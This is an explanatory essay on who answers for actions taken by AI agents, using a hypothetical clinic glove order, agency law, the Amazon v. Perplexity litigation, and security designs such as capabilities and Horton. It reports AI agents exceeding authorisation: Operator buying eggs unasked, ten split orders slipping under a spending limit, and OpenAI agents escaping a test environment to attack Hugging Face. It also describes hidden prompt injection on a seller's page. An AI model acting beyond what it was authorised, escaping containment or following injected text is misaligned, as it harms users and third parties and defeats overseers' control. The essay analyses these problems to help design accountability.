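# Accountability and responsibility for actions taken by AI agents

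## What it means to answer for something an AI agent did

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by acting through tools, accounts or other programs. People and companies use AI agents to send messages, buy goods, change databases and write code. Law, moral philosophy and computer security all deal with who has to explain such an action, who bears its consequences, and on what grounds.

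In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued guidance for companies called the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It gives updating a customer database and making a payment as examples of what AI agents can do. The framework holds that humans must remain accountable, but acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. People will therefore have to answer for actions that nobody watched.

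### From one request to many actions

Suppose Mira runs a clinic and tells her AI agent to keep it stocked, spending no more than €500 per order. The agent buys 40 boxes of the wrong gloves at €120 each, for a total of €4,800.

Between Mira's instruction and the delivery, the software repeated a loop many times. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how such a loop works. The agent program takes in the user's request and the current state, then passes the desired outcome to a language model. The model returns recommended steps, and the program uses its tools to carry them out. The program then accepts or rejects the results, reassesses the situation and continues. For Mira, one round might read the stock list, another search a supplier's catalogue and another pay. She wrote only one sentence, and the loop determined what to buy, how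 much and when. Several steps also changed records that belong to other people, such as the supplier's order book and the bank's ledger.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, defines such systems as ones that work towards goals over a period of time without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. A bank's standing order also pays while its owner sleeps, but the owner chose the payee and the sum. Nobody chose these gloves in that way, though somebody certainly started the buying.

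Something similar has happened with real money. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and gave it his address and his logins for grocery services. He only wanted it to search, but according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, Operator bought the eggs in under ten minutes for $31.

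### The parties

The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts it into service, which usually means connecting a model to tools, writing its standing instructions and giving people an interface. The user gives it a task. Shavit and colleagues point out that one company can hold more than one of these roles, and two companies can share a single role.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI agent acts. The user and the principal are often the same person, but when an employee types a request for an employer, the employee is only the user and the employer is the principal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request, so a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialised AI agent is that agent's user. Someone tracing an action back to its requester may therefore find another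 program and have to trace further. Affected outsiders hold none of these roles, but the action has consequences for them, as it did for the glove supplier who packed 40 boxes in good faith.

In law, an "agent" is a person. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites the definition in the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law: agency arises when one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents to do so. Mira's AI agent is not her agent in this sense, even if it does much the same work as a purchasing manager, because software, unlike a manager, cannot consent.

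### Five questions inside "who did it?"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart once told a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many jobs the word "responsible" does. In the version that *Hart on Responsibility* reproduces, the captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (his role), then got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (a cause). Hart distinguished four kinds of responsibility in all: role, causal, liability and capacity. "Who did it?" is just as crowded when an AI agent has acted. It runs together at least these questions:

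1. **Who caused it?** Whose conduct made a difference to whether it happened?
2. **Who authorised it?** Authorisation is a decision, by someone with the standing to make it, that another may take an action or a kind of action in their name. An approval is an authorisation in answer to a request.
3. **Whose action does it count as?** Attribution means treating an action as the action of a particular person or organisation.
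4. **Who must explain it?** Accountability is a duty to explain an action to others and to face consequences for it.
5. **Who pays, or suffers punishment?** Liability is a legal duty to compensate, or exposure to a legal penalty.

Moral responsibility overlaps with more than one item on the list. A person is morally responsible when it is fitting to praise or blame them, or when others may demand an answer from them.

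Causation alone does little to settle who should answer for what an AI agent did, because too many people can be said to have caused it. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an AI agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have required human consent, so each can blame another. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), adds that those who design and operate AI agents might also try to clear themselves by pointing to the software's relative autonomy.

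Authorisation helps identify which actions count as a person's own, but an action can count as theirs without it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the ordinary rule for human agents. If a principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to rely reasonably on an agent's apparent authority, the agent's act can bind the principal even without an express grant of that authority. The rule protects the outsider, who cannot see what passed between the principal and the agent. How far such rules apply to software agents is a separate legal question.

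Some recent work treats attribution as central to accountability. For actions with legal consequences, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability as a reliable way to trace an AI agent's action to a definite legal principal, with due process controlling who may trace it. When a fraudster hides behind an AI agent, being able to do this is most of what the victim needs. In Mira's case, tracing the order is easy and nobody disputes the result, since the order came from the clinic's account and the boxes went to the clinic's address. This identifies the person to ask but doesn't show what she had decided.

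Accountability starts with asking Mira to explain. In the standard definition, from the political scientist Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a superior or an auditor, and it need not be the actor's principal. Bovens denies that transparency is enough. A complete public log of Mira's purchases doesn't make anyone accountable until a particular person can question her about it and she can face consequences for her answer.

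An AI agent is a poor fit for the actor in this definition. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that an AI agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to confabulate reasons, and they wanted at least one human entity (a person, company or other legal body) to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Kolt notes that some legal scholars are more open to holding AI agents directly accountable. Loose use of the word "responsibility" makes this look easier than it is. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* gives the AI agent "ultimate responsibility" for shielding the user from harm and gives the user "final responsibility" for using the whole chain of services. Software can be responsible in the sense that it has a function and can fail at it, as a valve can, but that doesn't give it a duty to explain its actions to anyone.

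Having to explain harm is also different from being to blame for it. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff describes a driver who tells his neighbour that he has hit the neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame him straight away, but can expect an explanation and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. The driver might have swerved to avoid a child, which would justify what he did, or his steering might have failed although he had looked after the car, which would excuse it. Either explanation averts blame, but by giving it the driver accepts that he had to answer for the damage. He is to blame if he has no such explanation, or if his reason is inadequate, such as swerving to avoid a snail.

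*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same order to people who oversee AI agents: the principal owes reasons first, and faces blame only if the reasons fail. This seems right for the gloves, at least as a starting point. Mira's business partner may fairly ask her why there are 40 useless boxes in the storeroom before anyone has decided whether she was at fault. But the analogy is weak in one respect, because Duff's driver was at the wheel. Philosophers dispute whether the duty to answer extends to a result that one's software reached by steps of its own.

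According to a common analysis that Duff reports, people are morally responsible for what happened only if they had control over it and either knew about it or could have been expected to. AI agents make both conditions harder to meet, and some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems to owe an answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions.

A person can be liable without being at fault at all. English law makes it an offence to cause polluting matter to enter controlled water, and a person can be guilty even if they had no way of knowing they were doing so. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust, but courts can impose them. Insurance is a milder case, since an insurer who must pay for storm damage does not pay because anyone did wrong, as Gardner (2008) observes in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*. Kolt discusses allocating liability for AI agents by asking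 who could best have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. On that test, a deployer might have to pay for gloves that were Mira's purchase by every other measure.

### Three ways to mean "I did this"

Suppose Mira looks at the boxes and says "I did this." She may be reporting that the order came from her account because of something she set up. She may be claiming authorship, meaning that buying these gloves was her own action and that she had reasons for it. Or she may be accepting a duty to answer, telling the others they can bring their questions and the bill to her.

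Hart claimed in a 1949 essay that sentences like "Smith hit her" do more than describe. Luís Duarte d'Almeida's *Geach and Ascriptivism* (2016) reconstructs the argument. We see a man's blow land on a woman and say "Smith hit her." Then we learn that she stepped in the way while he was hammering in a nail, and we take the sentence back, or at least qualify it. Since the physical facts have not changed, Hart concluded that the sentence had never merely described them. It had ascribed responsibility, and an excuse could defeat the ascription.

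The philosopher Peter Geach objected that people also use the same words without ascribing anything to anyone. In the case of the gloves, a lawyer can say "if Mira ordered these gloves, the clinic owes €4,800" without accusing Mira. Together with the premise "Mira ordered these gloves", this implies that the clinic owes the money, but only if the words about Mira mean the same in both places. So their meaning cannot consist in accusing her. Hart accepted the criticism and disowned his essay. Duarte d'Almeida argues that he gave up too soon, because Geach refutes only the inference from what speakers do with a sentence to what it means, not the observation that people who say "I did it" are often admitting liability. Other critics complained that Hart had chosen a wrongful act as his example, and that most statements about who did what are not accusations. This is fair, but people still often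 use such sentences to admit liability, and the three readings of Mira's sentence depend only on that.

One reading can be true when another is false. If an unforeseeable fit leaves a driver unconscious and his car rolls into another, he can truly report that his car did the damage, but he was not the author of an action. Gardner makes the same point with a man who falls on a bystander after someone hits him. The explanation of his fall would be the same if he were a fridge. A clinic owner who was abroad all month, by contrast, can tell the supplier "that was us, talk to me" and take on a duty to answer for an order she neither placed nor knew of. Gardner's account also suggests that people can take on the duties that follow from a wrong by saying "I take responsibility", but that nobody can assume or confer the ability to give one's own reasons for an action.

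Companies' statements about their AI agents often keep to the factual reading. After the egg purchase, The Washington Post reported, OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why the agent sometimes failed to ask for confirmation. OpenAI partly answered for the purchase by explaining it, but attributed the mistake to Operator. In July 2026, according to Scientific American, OpenAI reported that its agent was behind an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That admission was more serious, but it still left open whether anyone had authorised the attack.

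### Three versions of the glove order

The following cases involve the same gloves, price and people. They differ only in how the order went through and in what Mira saw and decided.

In version 1, the AI agent showed Mira the whole order (the product, 40 boxes, €120 a box, €4,800) and she approved it. She had all the information she needed, which seems a good reason to call the purchase hers. But the order was nearly ten times the €500 limit she had set. Either she made an exception to her limit or she approved the order without taking in the total, and her click doesn't show which. The software also chose the wrong gloves, and it is not obvious that approving a mistake without noticing it makes the mistake one's own.

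In version 2, the AI agent placed ten orders of €480, four boxes each, without asking Mira. She made no decision about gloves, unless writing the rule that set the limit counts as one. Each order was within the limit as written, but the limit was very likely meant to prevent a bill like this one. A human employee who split a purchase this way would look devious, but the software may have kept reordering because the wrong gloves never raised the stock count for the right ones. An instruction to keep the clinic stocked also may not cover gloves that the clinic cannot use. In that case, the problem began with the first order, and the later ones only made it bigger.

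In version 3, Mira approved a prompt that said only "Reorder gloves?" She agreed to an order of some kind, but "reorder" suggests the usual gloves in the usual quantity, and on that reading her approval did not cover this order. The supplier knows nothing of the prompt and has an order from the clinic's account. The deployer has more to explain than in version 1, because whoever designed the prompt left out the product, the number of boxes and the price. Yet Mira could have refused to answer a question with so little detail.

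## The difference between what an agent is able to do and what someone authorised

In version 2 of the glove order, Mira's AI agent placed ten orders of €480 each without asking her about any of them. The computers worked properly and nobody broke in. Every order went through because it passed the checks that computers make before acting. Following one order through those checks shows what they can and cannot establish.

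### What the computers check

If the model recommends buying four boxes of gloves, nothing is bought until the agent program sends a request to the supplier's website. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call this step a tool invocation, meaning a request, shaped by a model, that causes a system outside the model to read, write, send or do something. They argue that systems should check authority at every tool invocation, instead of giving the AI agent a broad credential at the start and trusting it from then on.

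The first check is authentication, which is meant to establish who is making the request. The AI agent presents the clinic's password, or a token the website issued earlier as a substitute, and the website matches it to the clinic's account. This proves only that whoever or whatever sent the request has the clinic's credentials, so Mira, her business partner, the AI agent and a thief with the password would all pass.

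Permission comes next. It is a technical setting that lets an action go through. The agent program checks the €480 order against the €500 limit Mira set and sends it because it is within the limit. The website then applies its own rules, such as which accounts may buy medical supplies.

Finally, both systems log the time, account, product, price and result, so that someone can later audit what happened.

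Security engineers usually call the second check "authorisation". Surapani and colleagues define it as determining whether policy, scope, delegation, consent or entitlement allows a requested action. That definition covers both a stored number and a person's consent, and either can exist without the other. They acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that an AI agent may hold a valid token but lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

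### Why a passed check does not show a decision

Mira's instruction had two parts. A program could check "No more than €500 per order" by comparing two numbers, and the ten passed checks show only that €480 is below that limit. "Keep the clinic stocked" was left for the model to interpret, and no check compared the orders with it.

Mira's partner might answer that she chose the limit, so she authorised everything under it. This is partly right, because a standing rule can be an authorisation. If the AI agent had bought the right gloves, nobody would look for a further decision. But Mira authorised only what she meant the rule to cover, and the log doesn't record what that was. Other permissions don't come from a decision by the principal. They may be a developer's defaults, or settings that somebody forgot to change after an earlier task.

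Permissions also tend to be broader than the tasks they are granted for. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design proposal from the technology company Tencent, gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to organise a project's experimental results and write a summary. On an ordinary operating system, the agent may receive general abilities to read files, use the network and start other programs. Someone who takes control of the agent can combine these abilities to leak confidential data without breaking any single rule.

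Their remedy is a manifest, a list of the files, websites and tools the task needs, declared before the AI agent starts. The system then builds an environment in which nothing else is available. This would narrow the gap considerably. But the AI agent submits the manifest, so it records a person's decision only if a person reads and accepts it. They also assume that manifests and human approvals come from a trustworthy source.

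Tighter settings would have helped Mira too. With an additional cap of €1,000 a month, the first two orders would have gone through for a total of €960, and the program would have refused the third. The clinic would then have eight useless boxes instead of 40, but still nobody would have decided to buy them.

### Permitted or not, authorised or not

Since permission and authorisation can come apart in both directions, there are four combinations.

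| | Someone authorised it | Nobody authorised it |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Stock runs low and the AI agent orders one box of the clinic's usual gloves for €120. | Operator buys a dozen eggs for a journalist who only asked it to find the cheapest. |
| **Not permitted** | Mira tells the AI agent to buy a €900 medicine fridge, and the €500 limit stops the order. | OpenAI's AI agents escape from a test environment and hack Hugging Face. |

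Operator was using the journalist's own logins, so the grocery service had no reason to refuse the eggs.

The fridge case is more a nuisance than a danger, since Mira can raise the limit. But people who keep running into a limit are likely to loosen it permanently, and the looser setting then allows purchases they never had in mind.

In the Hugging Face case, no setting was supposed to allow what happened. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the AI agents exploited numerous vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems. The research organisation METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. An AI agent can therefore do more than its settings permit if the software that enforces them has holes. Calling the attack unauthorised assumes that no one at OpenAI ordered it, which fits the company's report that the agents had escaped from an environment meant to isolate them. However,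 people at OpenAI decided to run the test, and they can be asked about that decision.

### The confused deputy

Programs that act on other people's requests caused this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the computer scientist Norm Hardy, tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare offered customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The company gave the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could save statistics about its own use. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records.

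Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file. The compiler did, but only because Tymshare had given it that permission for another purpose. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the customer and Tymshare but could not indicate which one it was using for a particular request. The operating system applied its rule correctly, yet no one entitled to overwrite the billing records had decided to do so.

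Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. If customers must supply a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, a customer without one for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write there. The compiler keeps its own capability for saving statistics and uses it only for that.

Mira's AI agent is a deputy of the same kind, because she has let it use the clinic's account. Suppose the glove seller's product page contained text, hidden from human readers, instructing AI agents to buy four boxes and reorder every day. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions from a source that has none.

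Capabilities help less here than they did at Tymshare. They can keep the AI agent away from the clinic's patient records while it shops, but the agent still has to be able to order gloves, and text on a page can influence which gloves it orders and how many. A programmer could separate the two file names in Hardy's story, whereas a language model takes in the user's instruction and the seller's page together. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that sellers may legitimately try to make their pages persuasive to AI agents, so the line between advertising and interference may be hard to draw. The clinic's log would contain the same ten entries whether or not hidden text caused the glove orders.

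### Acting as the user and acting on the user's behalf

The way an AI agent signs in also affects what a log can show. If it uses Mira's password, or works in a browser where she has already logged in, the supplier's website treats it as Mira. This works on almost any site without the owner's cooperation. But the supplier's log shows only "Mira's clinic", whether she placed the order or the AI agent did. She could blame the AI agent for an order she placed herself, and she would have trouble proving that the AI agent had placed an order when it really had.

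Alternatively, the AI agent can have its own identity, so the log can show "purchasing agent, on behalf of Mira's clinic". RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard for exchanging access tokens, calls it impersonation when a program becomes indistinguishable from the user, and delegation when the program keeps its own identity while acting for the user. With delegation, the supplier can give the AI agent a lower spending limit than Mira's, or block its access while she continues to order by hand.

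Hiding a user's password from an AI agent protects the password, but the shop still can't tell who or what is shopping. Meta, which launched a personal AI agent called Muse in September 2026, said that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can use it without seeing their passwords. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports this alongside Amazon's complaint that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and both can be true.

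People can read too much into even a log that names both parties. Kellogg's short blog post *Agents Need Responsibility* argues that someone must always take responsibility for an AI agent's work. He praises the coding agent of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for naming both the AI agent and a human, whom he takes to be the person who verified the work. But the notice he reproduces records only that the AI agent "started work on behalf of" a user, when there was not yet any work to verify. In Mira's case, a log of this kind would spare the partner from wondering whether she had clicked ten times, but it would not show that she wanted the gloves.

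### Horton: a responsible party for each request

*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), by the computer scientists Mark Miller, James Donnelley and Alan Karp, presents Horton, a protocol for passing on access without losing track of who is using it. The paper starts from a trade-off between assigning blame and sharing access. Systems that keep a list of approved users make it clear whom to blame, but they make it awkward for one user to let another do something, so people share passwords. Capabilities are easy to pass on, but a bare capability doesn't identify the person using it.

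The protocol involves three parties. Alice can already send requests to Carol and wants Bob to be able to as well. Each party has a public identifier, which anyone may know, and a matching secret that only its owner holds.

1. Alice has a connection to Carol, and Carol's software logs everything that arrives through it under Alice's name.
2. Alice does not give this connection to Bob. Her software sends Carol's software Bob's public identifier and requests a new connection for him.
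3. Carol's software creates a connection with Bob's name attached and seals it so that only the holder of Bob's secret can open it.
4. Alice forwards the sealed package to Bob, along with Carol's public identifier. She cannot open it herself.
5. Bob's software opens the package and confirms that it came from Carol.
6. From then on, Carol's software logs Bob's requests under Bob's name, and Bob's software logs what it receives from Carol under hers.

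If Bob misbehaves, Carol can shut down his connection without affecting Alice's. Alice doesn't have to take the blame for what Bob does with his access, and Bob can't pass off his actions as hers. The connections handle this automatically, so the programs at either end don't need any code for it.

Step 3 raises a difficulty for AI agents because Horton moves responsibility from Alice to Bob along with the access. That makes sense if Bob is a person or a company, but if Bob is Mira's AI agent, the supplier's log assigns the orders to software, which cannot answer for them. The identifier would have to lead to a person or company that had agreed to answer for the AI agent, and cryptography alone can't create that agreement. Horton also doesn't compare Bob's requests with what Alice wanted from him, so in version 2 it would have attached the right name to each of ten unwanted orders.

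### What current systems lack

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, selected from about 180 and covering 2023 to mid-2026, to see how far current AI agents have progressed. They set three conditions for any consequential action: it should be traceable to a human principal, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge by that person afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably meet all three from beginning to end.

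This is partly because the chain from a person to an action has grown long. Their model has five layers: the user, the deployer, a main AI agent that plans the work, other AI agents that it gives subtasks to, and the tools. In a well-formed chain, authority can shrink at each handover but never grow. If Mira's AI agent may spend €500 and passes the price comparison to another AI agent, the second agent should not be able to spend anything. They cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to act and not just to read.

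They name two main gaps. The first is runtime enforcement, which means checking each action against the delegated task as it happens. The second is what they call aggregation bounds, which are limits on what a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to. Mira's ten orders are a small example of the second.

The review is limited because it leaves more to judgement than a measurement of deployed systems would. It describes itself as a narrative review, and it judges existing mechanisms against its own requirements. But *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, points in a similar direction. It counts standards for identifying AI agents among the missing infrastructure on which other safeguards depend. It also explains why a single company cannot supply this infrastructure. A company that runs every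 AI agent in a system can impose its own rules on all of them, but once its agents deal with those of suppliers and customers, it needs shared rules, and on the open internet there may be no common authority to write them.

### When the account holder says yes and the site owner says no

In Horton, Carol's software has to create Bob's connection, so Carol can refuse it. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in a dispute over such a refusal.

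In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and bar them from the parts of the site behind a login. Comet's agent worked inside customers' accounts without identifying itself, and Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish the agent's activity from a human's.

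Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On her reading, a customer's permission did not override Amazon's refusal to allow access.

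The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals court ruling on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. But the judges did not decide whose consent was needed. Smith (2026) explained for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers in the first place.

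The reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. Amazon argued that Perplexity was the one acting because its servers direct the Assistant. Perplexity replied that the Assistant is mere software, with no intent beyond the user's directions. The court observed that the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool, so the person who accesses Amazon is the user. The judges were also wary of a reading that could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability.

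This answers a question about attribution but leaves the one about authorisation open. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court had held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had consented. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed access there without discussing it. He also limited the new ruling to the facts on record and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

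A customer can authorise an order and the use of their money to pay for it, but they can't decide for Amazon what kinds of software may use its store. A buyer can therefore fully authorise a purchase that involves a visit the site owner has forbidden. Whether the law should let the site owner forbid that visit is a separate question, which concerns competition as much as responsibility.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September, Constantin reports, it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also begun to block Muse, telling customers that "continued access by an unauthorized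 AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. The customers had sent Muse there themselves, so "unauthorized" can only mean that Amazon had not authorised it.

Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that a federal judge had narrowed Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The appeals court tied its reasoning to the system described to it, so the result could be different if the assistant works differently on a phone.

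The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would largely remove site owners' power to refuse AI agents. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the bill would give users a "right of delegation" on large platforms, which would have to admit registered AI agents on the same terms as users. The agents would enter through a separate interface instead of posing as the user in a browser, and a platform could still revoke access in appropriate cases, subject to review. According to a summary from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, agents would also have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation.

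The bill comes close to a legal version of Horton in which Carol must cooperate. It would settle whether the AI agent may enter and let the site know that it was dealing with one, but it would not settle whether the user authorised a particular purchase. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The bill has no rule on who bears the loss when a properly identified AI agent does something its user never authorised, or on when an AI agent can legally bind its user. The firm describes the bill as pending before the Senate commerce committee.

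### Whether responsibility is just the audit part of security

A security engineer could object that none of this requires a separate idea of responsibility. The computer scientist Butler Lampson called authentication, authorisation and auditing the "gold standard" of computer security, because all three begin with Au, the chemical symbol for gold. Auditing exists so that people can find out who did what and hold them accountable. On this view, Mira's log is simply a poor one. A good log would show which instruction each order came from, who set the limit, what Mira saw on her screen and which web pages the model had read. The engineer could argue that such a record would leave no further questions about responsibility. Horton supports this view somewhat, because its designers built an answer to "who did it?" into the software.

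The objection is right that many disputes over AI agents will be about facts, and that a company that kept no usable log can't properly account for what its agent did. Signing records so that others can check them would also make it harder to change the account later.

If Mira had a perfect log, it would show that she set a limit of €500, that she never saw the orders and that the model misread the stock list. She and her partner could accept every entry and still disagree about whether her rule covered ten orders in a row, and whether she should have foreseen them. Evidence can help settle those questions, but someone still has to judge what she meant and what others could fairly expect of her.

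The Amazon case shows the same thing in court. According to Smith, the parties agreed on the main features of the system: what the browser sent, what Perplexity's servers received, and that those servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. But the district judge concluded that Perplexity had probably entered the accounts, while the appeals court concluded that the users had. The courts disagreed about what counts as access and who counts as doing it, which more detailed logs would not have resolved.

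Surapani and colleagues' third condition is that a person can contest an action afterwards. Like Bovens's definition of accountability, this requires more than a record. Somebody needs the power to reverse the order or compensate for it. With a better log, Mira's partner would at least know whether to complain to Mira, the glove seller or the company that deployed the AI agent.

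## When an approval makes the action the approver's own

In version 1 of the glove order, Mira saw the product, the quantity and the total, and approved the purchase. Most people would call it her purchase, although software picked the gloves and sent the order. Thomas Hobbes set out the idea behind that judgement in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he explains how one party's words and actions can belong to another. Quentin Skinner, in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007), describes the chapter as Hobbes's fullest treatment of authorisation.

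### Hobbes on authors and actors

Hobbes borrowed the term "actor" from the theatre for someone who speaks or acts as another's representative. If the person represented owns those words and actions, that person is their author, and the actor acts "by authority". Hobbes compared an author's right to do an action with an owner's right to possess goods. The holder of either right can let someone else exercise it. An agreement that an actor makes by authority binds the author as if he had made it himself.

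The agreement binds the person who gave the authority only "so far-forth as is in their Commission, but no farther". Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has does so at his own risk. This rule is harsher on the glove supplier than the modern rule of apparent authority. If the actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone.

Hobbes also discussed things that cannot authorise anyone. An overseer can act for a bridge or a hospital, but his authority comes from its owners or governors. A guardian can act for a child, but the child cannot be the author of the guardian's actions unless he later gains the use of reason and judges them reasonable. Pagan gods held property through officials whose authority came from the state, because in his view an idol is nothing and so cannot grant authority.

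In all these cases a person represents a thing, and an AI agent reverses those roles. If Mira's AI agent hands a subtask to another AI agent and "approves" its proposal, that approval has no author of its own, so any authority in it has to come from Mira. The rule about pretended authority also doesn't work here. Hobbes could hold a dishonest steward to an unauthorised bargain, but software can't keep a bargain or compensate anyone for breaking one. So on his theory, an order outside Mira's commission would belong to nobody who could answer for it. The deployer might stand in for the missing actor, but Hobbes gives no reason why it should be the deployer and not Mira.

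### Six ways of saying yes

People can authorise an AI agent's actions in several forms, and they decide much more in some than in others.

| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Keep the clinic stocked." | The product, the quantity and the seller |
| Standing rule | "No more than €500 per order." | How often the AI agent may use the rule, and for what |
| Approval of a plan | Mira accepts a proposal to compare three suppliers and buy ten boxes from the cheapest. | Whether a changed step still belongs to the plan |
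| Approval of one action | Mira clicks yes to a complete order. | Whether she took in what she saw |
| Failure to object | The AI agent announces that it will order at five o'clock unless Mira stops it, and she doesn't. | Whether she saw the message |
| Ratification | Mira finds the boxes and tells the supplier that she will keep them. | Whether she knew the relevant facts when she accepted |

Failure to object is the weakest of these forms of approval. Mira's silence expresses a decision only if she knew of the proposal, had time and an easy way to stop it, and had agreed beforehand that her silence would count as approval. A deployer can't create that agreement by announcing it in a notification.

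Ratification comes too late to guide the action. If Mira keeps the gloves because a colleague turns out to like them, she takes over the order and its bill, but she doesn't become the person who chose them. Hobbes's grown-up child is in the same position towards what the guardian did. (The law has its own conditions for ratification, which belong to a later section.)

### The argument in five premises

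The case for saying that an approved action is the approver's own can be set out like this:

1. The approver was entitled to decide.
2. What the approver saw is what the AI agent did.
3. The approver understood it.
4. The approver could have refused.
5. The action fell within the scope and time of the approval.
6. Therefore the action is the approver's own.

"Own" here means authorship, not liability.

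An approver can own an action that she had no right to approve. Mira may spend the clinic's money, at least within whatever limits she and her partner have agreed, but her receptionist may not. If the prompt appears on the receptionist's screen and she clicks yes, it would be odd to conclude that the order is nobody's. By Hobbes's rule on pretended authority, it is the receptionist's alone. If the approver is entitled to approve the order, it also counts as the clinic's.

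Someone can have permission to make a change and still doubt that they are authorised to make it. In July 2026 Jonathan Corbet was preparing a change to the rules on AI for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He had permission to apply it, but Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, wrote that he was nervous about doing so because he didn't think it was his role to set such policy, and he asked others whether they agreed.

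The match between what Mira saw and what happened can never be complete. Even the full order in version 1 left out the thickness of the gloves and the name of the courier. If every omission defeated the approval, no approval would make a purchase the approver's own. The premise has to mean that what Mira saw matched what happened in the respects that mattered to the decision, which gives a lot of power to whoever designs the prompt. Product, quantity and price clearly matter to someone buying gloves, and the prompt in version 3 showed none of them beyond the word "gloves". Digital signatures and hashes can help to check whether the order Mira saw is identical to the order the supplier received.

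Must Mira also have understood the order? People who sign contracts without reading them are usually held to them, and for a good reason: otherwise the careless could escape every bad bargain. That suggests replacing "understood it" with "had a fair chance to understand it". But the replacement changes what follows. If Mira read the order and wanted it, she can give her reasons for buying 40 boxes. If she clicked without reading, she has no such reasons, and what she must explain is why she didn't look. Both give her partner something to ask about, but only the first makes her the author of the purchase in the full sense. (How often people do look is a matter for evidence, and a later section takes it up.)

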